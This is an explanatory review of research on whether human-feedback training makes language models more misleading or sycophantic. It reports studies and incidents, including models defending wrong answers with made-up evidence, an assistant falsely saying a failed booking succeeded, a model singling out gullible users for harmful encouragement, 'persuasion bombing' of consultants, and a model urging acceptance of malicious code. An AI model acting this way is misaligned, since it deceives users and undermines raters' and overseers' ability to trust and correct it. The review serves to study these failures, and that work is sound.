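Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including satisfying the person's initial values, their final values, or the values they would have developed without the AI. Each one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. The mathematics also does not determine which influence is unwanted, because the same structure could describe a good teacher who gives a reluctant student a love of poetry. This matters most for rating when there is no answer key. If a rater is persuaded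 to accept a wrong date, the date is still wrong, but if an answer changes their idea of what good advice is, the developer has to decide whether the old standard or the new one should count.

### When the incentive disappears

In the approval example, the reward for defending errors comes entirely from the gap between 65% and 40%. If raters can check every answer easily and reliably, they reject wrong answers however well the model defends them, and the gap closes.

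Checking only some answers still helps a great deal. Suppose raters check half of the answers, chosen at random, and always judge those correctly. Defending errors still raises the model's approval, but by five points instead of ten. Turning a defended wrong answer into a right one raises its chance of approval by 57.5 points instead of 15. Partial checking works only if the model can't predict which answers raters will check. If raters always verify dates and never look up quotations, training will favour invented quotations.

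Honest answers also have to earn enough reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether programs contained bugs. Calling a program correct earned a fixed reward without any check. Calling it buggy earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. On a buggy program, honesty should survive roughly when the model's success rate at finding such an input, multiplied by the reward for finding one, exceeds the fixed reward for bluffing. With a 70% success rate and a reward of 1, for instance, the reward for bluffing must be less than 0.7.

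No run above that threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and some runs slightly below it recovered because the model got better at finding bugs. But when honest attempts received about three times as much reward as bluffs on average, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A computer did the checking, so the threshold is only a rough guide to human raters. Still, it suggests that raters make bluffing more attractive when they punish an honest "I don't know", as raters did in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

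Raters can also wait to see the outcome before they rate. A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a chat has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant has influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first, such as whether the television the shopper chose really has the promised resolution. The simulation may be inaccurate, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, raising false hopes won't earn the assistant a better rating.

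The incentive can also be absent when raters are fallible. If they misjudge plain answers as often as well-defended ones, their errors add noise but don't favour persuasion. A few clear losses can also outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose raters prefer a well-defended wrong answer to each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but to a tenth only 5% of the time. The wrong answer's Bradley-Terry score is then slightly lower than the corrections' scores on average, so gentle training would make it less common.

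Finally, if raters find good arguments convincing and bad ones unconvincing, arguing for an answer helps right answers more than wrong ones. Rewarding persuasive answers would then teach the model to explain itself well, and raters would approve fewer wrong answers as it became more persuasive.

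## Has training on human feedback made models more misleading?

In theory, RLHF rewards persuasion whenever raters are more likely to approve a mistake if it is well defended. The best-known test of whether this happens in practice is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, which compared models before and after RLHF on a reading task and a programming task.

### Raters before and after the training

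In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, answered questions about long passages. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

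The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. People in a pilot study had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so in training the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. The correlation between this rule's results and a person's verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63).

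Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to the reading questions under the three-minute limit, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. The researchers had already used a trial round to drop people who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
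|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last row compares false approvals on the same questions, those the model got wrong both before and after training. Wen and colleagues report increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increases were 59% and 62%. With the Chatbot Arena reward, false approvals rose by 23.5 points, a relative increase of 50%. The paper's percentages for the rises in approval also appear to be percentage points.

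Because correctness hardly changed, the first two rows show where the extra errors came from. Approving another wrong answer raises both approval and the error rate, while rejecting another right answer raises the error rate but lowers approval. In the programming and Chatbot Arena runs, practically all the extra errors were therefore approvals of wrong answers. In the task-specific run, raters made sixteen more errors per hundred judgments, about five of which were rejections of right answers, and they ended up wrong more than half the time.

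The error rate rose for most raters (71% in the task-specific run, 76% in the Chatbot Arena run and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people do not explain the result. Raters did not try less hard either, since they spent as long on the trained model's reading answers as on the original's, and slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The programming result is the least certain, because it comes from only ten people and is barely statistically significant.

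The raters' comments suggest how the training misled them. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were consistent. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained version's was more relevant. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote.

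### Rewarding the truth instead

Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for being correct, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

The programming comparison is clean because the rewards differed only in whether a program had to pass the two easiest tests or all of them. With the stricter reward, raters became both more confident and better at judging when to be confident. The reading comparison is harder to interpret because the new reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument. Training therefore gave the model no incentive to argue better, its arguments stayed unconvincing, and many raters answered that they were unsure. We can't tell from this what would happen if the reward favoured both correct answers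 and good arguments, which is closer to what a human rater provides.

### The missing passages

Lukas Fluri and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems when they ran its code. The training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as no longer answerable. The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the passage. The original paper's appendix lists the training inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss this.

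If a model can't find the right answer and the reward model scoring it can't recognise that answer, the model can raise its score only by arguing better. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then repeated the run that used the Chatbot Arena reward, with several changes. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain how to recognise word-for-word quotations from the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. Reward and accuracy now rose together, so the effect had vanished.

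In a further run, they removed the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, the pattern they had treated as a sign that a model was exploiting the reward. The missing passages therefore explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the original pattern also seems to have depended on the older model or its instructions.

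This further run can't show whether the model became more misleading. The original experiment reported near-chance accuracy combined with more convincing arguments, which only human raters could have detected, and Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, though they point out that it had the same flaw.

They found milder problems in the programming task. The software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The evidence from programming is therefore more reliable than the evidence from reading, even though fewer people took part.

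### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied in the same publication that they had deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision, but had never prompted a model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving them. They argued that developers often use rewards a model can exploit, and that this doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They said they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because a person in a hurry can't check a long article either, and because earlier experiments had also given judges less information than the AI had. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

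The point about hurried raters is fair, since many raters do work under time limits. Fluri and colleagues object that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The defence is weaker for the model in training, because a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. Still, developers do train models on some questions the models can't answer, and for those the set-up is less artificial than it looks.

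The criticism concerns how the researchers trained the models and does not cast doubt on the human judgments. People who could read the passage did approve many more wrong answers after the training. The reading result is best understood as an example of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. It is a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF increases false approvals, and is probably too high. Fluri and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had already co-written a study of that incentive.

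### A chatbot that knows the facts

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study with a newer model. The closest later work used AI raters, but it avoids the problem of the missing passages.

Liang and colleagues, who proposed showing raters a simulated outcome, first tested what happens when raters don't see one. They trained a shopping assistant that could see a table of each product's features and prices, which the shopper could not see. Another language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and rated the assistant before finding out whether the choice was good. The researchers scored each choice as −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

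As training went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, meaning that on average the shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, although neither did. The assistant had the facts, so the shopper's lack of information was enough for it to learn to misreport them.

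Liang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants, who made better choices and were more satisfied when the assistant had learned from simulated outcomes. But people took part only after the training, so the study provides little evidence of how often human ratings would have taught the assistant to lie.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after RLHF in a marketplace test. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

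### Simulated users with weaknesses

In 2024, Williams and Carroll trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Meta had already trained the model to behave safely. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions, to leave out the risks of harmful choices users were considering, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

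The researchers then made most users in the therapy-like conversations reward good advice. A small share, as little as 2%, rewarded encouragement instead, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions and encourage only them. It did so even when the descriptions did not hint at gullibility, so it could use other signs of who would reward it.

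Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models' scores were the same as before training.

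These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward which behavior. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find a weakness in a small minority of users, but not how many real users have such a weakness or how strongly it affects their ratings. Companies that train on their users' ratings do something similar with real people, and two have published what happened.

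### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

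The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still calls this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Other changes may have contributed, such as better use of what the model remembered about each user. The company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

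Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it on the basis of these results, despite the testers' vague unease, and has since called this the wrong decision.

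The trial could not have served as an independent check, because it measured how much users liked the model, partly through thumbs ratings, and the training had also rewarded the model for thumbs ratings. A model that wins approval by flattery will do well in both the training and the trial. The testers, by contrast, judged the model against OpenAI's written principles rather than by whether it pleased them.

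Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, but it did not promise to stop training on user feedback.

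The episode is good evidence that a widely used model became more sycophantic after an update that included user ratings. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but not whether users came to believe anything false.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta ran a more controlled test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would mark with a heart. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both based on the judgments of paid annotators. They released three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the hearts counted in training, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

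| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts are relative. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so even the 28% increase adds only about 0.28 hearts per thousand messages. The difference is still reliable because there were millions of messages, and the training must have caused it because each version went to randomly chosen users.

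The trained chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers did not get longer. They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, so the chatbots learned to end conversations. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

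This clumsy trick probably deceived nobody. More worrying for accuracy, the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, although users often gave hearts to answers that seemed correct. It also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Han and colleagues relied on the other two reward models to make up for this. They did not measure whether users believed more false statements.

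Live trials can catch some failures of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot designed to be engaging company. The reward model scored the twelfth version above its predecessor on 70.7% of users' prompts, but on only 43.7% of the team's own prompts. When real users tried the new version, a measure of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model without pleasing people, and the developers now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

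However, this check worked only because engagement fell. If a model exploits a real human weakness, such as liking to be agreed with, the reward model will score its responses higher and users will prefer them too, so the trial will look like a success, as OpenAI's did.

### Paid raters and users

Users and paid raters don't divide neatly into those who reward flattery and those who reward accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compares three sets of human ratings by how often people chose the more agreeable answer. The table shows the percentage of choices that favored the more agreeable answer minus the percentage that favored the less agreeable one.

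| | Chatbot Arena users | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages containing a claim | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Mistaken moral or personal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, Anthropic's paid crowdworkers preferred answers that agreed with the person slightly more than users did, but much of this preference was harmless, because agreement is often right. When the person had made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships and needed correcting, users strongly preferred the answer that went along with it, but crowdworkers showed hardly any such preference. As the stakes rose, users' preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

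The groups judged different answers to different questions, under different instructions. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and that purpose may have made them think more carefully about what they endorsed. The contrast may therefore come as much from the task as from who was paid. That would be encouraging, because developers can change the instructions they give raters.

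Williams and Carroll give another reason to expect more trouble from training on users' feedback than on paid raters' feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, and the model can adapt to that person. The difference is smaller when paid raters hold the conversations themselves, as some do. Williams and Carroll also suggest that the results of Wen and colleagues probably underestimate what would happen with real users, since paid raters should be harder to manipulate. That argument is much weaker now that the reading result looks inflated.

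In Meta's experiment, users' hearts and helpfulness usually went together, but the two kinds of feedback conflicted when the developers gave hearts a lot of weight. The more hearts counted, the lower the chatbot scored on a standard learned from paid annotators. That standard limited how much hearts could shape the chatbot. A similar conflict may have arisen with GPT-4o when the new signals weakened the main one, though OpenAI does not say whether the main signal included paid raters' judgments.

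Experiments with paid raters directly measured people approving more wrong answers after the models were trained, but the models were small, and the training for the reading task had serious flaws. Companies have trained chatbots on users' ratings in real products, but they measured approval, tone and helpfulness, not whether users had been misled about a fact. It is therefore fairly well established that training on users' approval can make a chatbot more ingratiating. The evidence that training on paid raters' approval makes a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right comes mainly from the programming experiment, which had ten student raters.

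## What happens when a professional questions an AI's answer?

Most raters read a finished answer and score it. A professional who uses a chatbot at work can also question the answer, and the chatbot can reply. This exchange should help if the model corrects its wrong answers and explains its right ones, but it could do harm if the model defends wrong answers well or abandons right ones. The best-known evidence comes from consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a business case that it tended to get wrong.

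### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The conversations come from a randomised experiment with 758 BCG consultants, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The paper first came out in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). About half of the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task within GPT-4's abilities. The other 373 worked on the business case.

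The consultants had to tell the head of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with insiders. Details in the interviews changed the answer, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. BCG staff and the researchers adapted the case from the firm's job interviews and tested it to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle if a consultant just pasted in the materials.

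| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training in how to prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Score for coherence (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Unlike the hurried rater paid a flat fee, these professionals had reason to think hard, because the case resembled their daily work and their performance could affect their bonuses. They still over-relied on GPT-4 and did worse with it than without it. Training in how to use the model did not prevent this. The trained group did worst, although the ten-point gap between it and the untrained GPT-4 group could be due to chance.

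On the shoe tasks, consultants who had the same model, GPT-4, completed 12.2% more, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers than those without it. A consultant who distrusted GPT-4 everywhere because of the business case would have lost these gains.

For the last row of the table, business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part graded how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while right ones written without it averaged 6. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong, and those who got it wrong with GPT-4 may have differed from them in other ways. The graders also weren't asked whether the recommendation was correct, so a high score doesn't mean they accepted a wrong answer. But a manager who reads only the final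 memo has much the same information as these graders, and will tend to find a wrong recommendation written with AI better argued than a right one written without it.

These results don't show that GPT-4 talked anyone out of a correct view, because someone who pasted in the files and copied the answer without any argument would also have got the case wrong.

### How GPT-4 replied to questions

Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined the conversations in a later paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that they studied 72 consultants who had tried to check GPT-4's output, and that they logged 4,339 prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The two figures are probably compatible, because the two groups that had GPT-4 for the business case totaled 244 consultants,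 and the 72 would be those who questioned it.

The 4,339 prompts probably also come from all 244 people. If they came from only 72, each person would have averaged about 60 prompts in roughly half an hour, or one every 30 seconds, compared with about 18 each for 244 people.

The researchers counted three kinds of message as attempts to check the output, which Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, list as fact-checking, exposing flaws and pushing back. They then sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies under the three headings of Aristotle's rhetoric:

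- **Credibility (ethos).** GPT-4 apologised for an error but treated it as minor, displayed its calculations, or shifted responsibility to the user.
- **Logic (logos).** It compared the brands using precise-looking figures, and recast the analysis so that it still supported the first conclusion.
- **Emotion (pathos).** It agreed with the consultant, copied the consultant's wording and wrote of what "we" had found.

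When a consultant challenged one of its answers, GPT-4 replied, "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data". In reply to another objection, it said, "You are correct in your assessment". GPT-4 did not necessarily change its recommendation after agreeing in this way.

Walsh reports that GPT-4's attempts at persuasion intensified as the consultants persisted. GPT-4 first added statistics to support its conclusion. If the consultant pressed further, it added apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort, and after that it used a wider mix of all three kinds of appeal. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of their own article, adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had asked for, which could overwhelm a consultant's own judgment.

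Not many people can have gone through the whole sequence. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, counts 132 attempts at checking in the study. If each of the 72 consultants made at least one, at most 30 could have made three or more.

GPT-4 had no instructions to persuade, unlike the models in most persuasion experiments. The consultants used its default settings, so whatever it did to defend its answers was part of its normal behaviour at the time.

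### Persuasion or explanation?

If a consultant asks how an assistant reached a figure, an honest assistant would show the calculation, which would make its reply longer, more detailed and more numerical. It would also apologise for real mistakes. The reply about missing financial data would be useful if the consultant had forgotten to include the data, and misleading otherwise. So the presence of a tactic doesn't show that GPT-4 was trying to win an argument or that it misled anyone.

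The categories also overlap. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), which compares how people and language models respond to persuasive replies, uses the same three. It counts statistics and factual evidence as appeals to logic, and reserves credibility for experience, expertise and authoritative sources. Randazzo and colleagues, however, put displayed calculations under credibility. A table of growth rates could therefore go in either category, depending on whether the coder thinks it is meant to prove the point or to look thorough. The reliability of the counts for each kind of appeal depends on these judgments.

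A stronger test would compare GPT-4's replies when its first answer was right with its replies when it was wrong. If it produced the same apologies and figures in both cases, a consultant couldn't tell whether an answer was right from how well GPT-4 defended it. If it defended right answers at length and gave up wrong ones, the same tactics would be harmless. The business case can't provide this comparison because the researchers chose it so that GPT-4 would tend to be wrong.

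The experiment's comparison group had no AI at all. The researchers randomised access to GPT-4 and training in its use, but not whether a consultant questioned it, so those who did may have been more careful than their colleagues, or more confused. To measure the effect of questioning, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same wrong answer, let only some of them discuss it with the model, and compare their final decisions.

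Such a comparison matters because the consultants' mistakes have more than one possible source. The two GPT-4 groups together made 85 wrong recommendations, about 47 more than they would have made at the error rate of consultants working alone. Some of those extra errors may have come from people who objected and then accepted GPT-4's defence, and others from people who never objected. Walsh describes the replies that the 72 consultants received but does not report how many of them recommended the wrong brand.

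GPT-4 does seem to have persuaded at least some consultants. Fortune (2026) reports on a related paper by some of the same researchers, which grouped the consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. Some of those who worked through the case in constant dialogue with it asked it to check its own work, and its confident justification then convinced them of a wrong answer. This shows that trained professionals can be misled while following what sounds like good practice, but not how often it happens.

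That second paper also found that accuracy differed with how the consultants worked. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, about 60% of them worked in constant dialogue with GPT-4. Another 27% handed over the whole case in one or two prompts, and 44% of these used the output without changing a word. The remaining 14% did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 only for specific help. One, for example, asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. This last group gave the most accurate recommendations.

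The consultants who kept the analysis away from the chatbot may have been the most accurate because they avoided its arguments, or because they were better analysts to begin with. The finding fits both explanations equally well, because the consultants chose how to work and confident analysts had the least reason to hand the analysis over. The group was also small, at about 34 people if the paper covers the same 244.

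Downes, a critic of the persuasion study, doubts that the case had a correct answer and suggests that a student might reasonably defend a different view from a professor's. But more than five in six consultants working alone reached the same recommendation, which would be surprising if the case had no correct answer. Downes argues more convincingly that GPT-4, when asked to validate its answer, gave reasons for it, as people do. On this view, the request is part of the problem, and a question like "What would make this wrong?" is more likely to draw out objections than "Can you justify this?"

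Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that GPT-4's logic "is designed for adoption and stickiness", meaning that it keeps people using the product. RLHF could plausibly have had this effect, since it rewards whatever raters approve of. But transcripts from one finished model can't show which part of its training produced the behaviour, let alone what its developer intended.

### Models that back down

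Other researchers have documented the opposite fault, in which a model gives up a right answer because someone objects to it. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measured how readily models correct a mistake and how readily they abandon a correct answer. The models answered questions from an academic test and a safety test. A challenger then spent three turns arguing for the right answer if the model had been wrong, or for a wrong answer if it had been right.

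The table shows how often the models had changed their answer by the third turn. The first two columns of figures give averages for GPT-4o and its smaller version, and the last two for seven small open models.

| Challenger's method | GPT-4o models: wrong answer corrected | GPT-4o models: right answer abandoned | Small models: wrong answer corrected | Small models: right answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
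| Repeating the claim | 78% | 32% | 84% | 76% |
| Citing evidence | 86% | 41% | 83% | 74% |
| Appealing to negative emotion | 81% | 35% | 81% | 66% |

The GPT-4o models distinguished somewhat between good and bad objections, since they gave way about twice as often when their original answer was wrong as when it was right. The small models hardly distinguished between them. Repetition alone made them abandon three-quarters of their right answers, and evidence was slightly less effective than repetition.

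Suppose a model like GPT-4o answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A reviewer then challenges every answer in this way, citing evidence each time. At the rates in the table, the model corrects 17 of its 20 mistakes but abandons 33 of its 80 right answers. It ends up with 64 right answers, 16 fewer than before the challenges. In about two-thirds of the 50 cases where it backed down, its original answer was right. A reviewer who took a concession as proof of an error would therefore usually be wrong, and the model's own reply would have caused this under-reliance.

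In the same example, the model keeps its original answer 50 times, and 47 of those answers are right, so keeping the answer is a good sign. It was a bad sign in the BCG case, because GPT-4 kept a recommendation that the researchers had expected it to get wrong. How much a reviewer can learn from a model keeping its answer depends on how often the model is right about that kind of question, and a reviewer who knew this would have less need to question the model.

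Differences between the tests might explain why GPT-4 kept its recommendation when GPT-4o so often gave way. The challenger in the later tests always proposed a particular alternative and kept pressing for it, whereas many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification. A multiple-choice question also forces the model to either keep or change its answer, while in an open discussion it can concede a point about one brand's sales and still recommend that brand. Both models may therefore have the same habit of accommodating a person's objection, and whether they change their conclusion may depend on how the person objects.

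### Newer models and other professions

The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results may not hold for current models. When a professional disagrees with a more accurate model, the professional is more often the one who is mistaken, so listening to the model's defence becomes a better policy on average. But the model's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, and it may argue for them more skilfully.

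Evidence on whether skill protects people is also mixed. In the business case, consultants who had solved a similar practice case without AI were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the main one right. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* contrasts two studies from other fields. In one, by Choi and Schwarcz, AI greatly helped the weakest students in law school exams, while the strongest did worse with it. In the other, AI advice helped high performers among small-business owners in Kenya and harmed low performers. These studies measured the combined effect of an AI adviser's information, mistakes and manner of arguing.

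*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model tried, without being asked, to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and that human vigilance stopped it. Levy and colleagues also surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about how much persuasion would sway overseers.

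## How can the influence on a rater be measured?

A rater may approve a wrong answer because its argument persuaded them, or because they would have missed the mistake anyway. Nobody can tell which from a single judgment, so researchers show different versions of the same answers to comparable groups of raters and compare the groups' verdicts.

### The basic experiment

The researcher starts with questions that have an agreed answer, picks one right and one wrong answer to each, and writes two versions of every answer, a neutral one that states it and a persuasive one that argues for it. A computer assigns the versions to raters at random, so the groups differ in skill and care only by chance. No rater sees both versions of an answer, because the contrast would reveal the purpose of the experiment. To test a source cue, the researcher changes only the named source of a text, as Hovland and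 Weiss did when they attributed the same article to either Oppenheimer or *Pravda*.

It is hard to change how an answer is presented without changing its content. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound assertive, the models also made more mistakes. A researcher who wants to test tone alone can instead edit finished answers, then check that both versions make the same factual claims and are about the same length.

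The choice of comparison group also affects the result. Researchers should randomly assign some of a study's raters to see no argument. Palta and colleagues instead took their no-argument ratings from an earlier study.

In experiments at Google DeepMind for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared people who chatted with a model that argued for one side with people who read cards that favoured one side. The difference between the groups measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided information, which is less than the total effect of the persuasion. It also depends on how persuasive the cards are. The model had the least effect on health decisions, where the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other people.

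### Poorer judgment or greater leniency?

Suppose raters judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each version, with these invented results:

| | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 80 | 85 |
| Wrong answers approved | 30 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 67.5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.16 | −0.52 |

The fall in accuracy could mean that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or that they approved more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. In this theory, each answer gives the rater an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some right ones. The rater approves every answer whose impression is above a cut-off.

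- **Discrimination**, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, measured in standard deviations. A rater with a d′ of zero cannot tell them apart.
- **The criterion**, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative criterion means the rater is lenient, and a positive one means the rater is strict.

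Both can be calculated from H, the share of right answers approved, and F, the share of wrong answers approved:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. 80% of the area under the curve lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above the average, so z(0.80) is 0.842. For the neutral text, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of −0.16. For the persuasive text, z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.50) is 0, which gives a d′ of 1.04 and a criterion of −0.52.

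The persuasive text therefore made raters both more lenient and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved about 89 right answers and 43 wrong ones, and their accuracy would have been 72.5%. A developer can correct for leniency by asking raters to be stricter, but poorer discrimination is harder to fix. With a d′ of 1.04 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even the best cut-off gives an accuracy of only about 70%.

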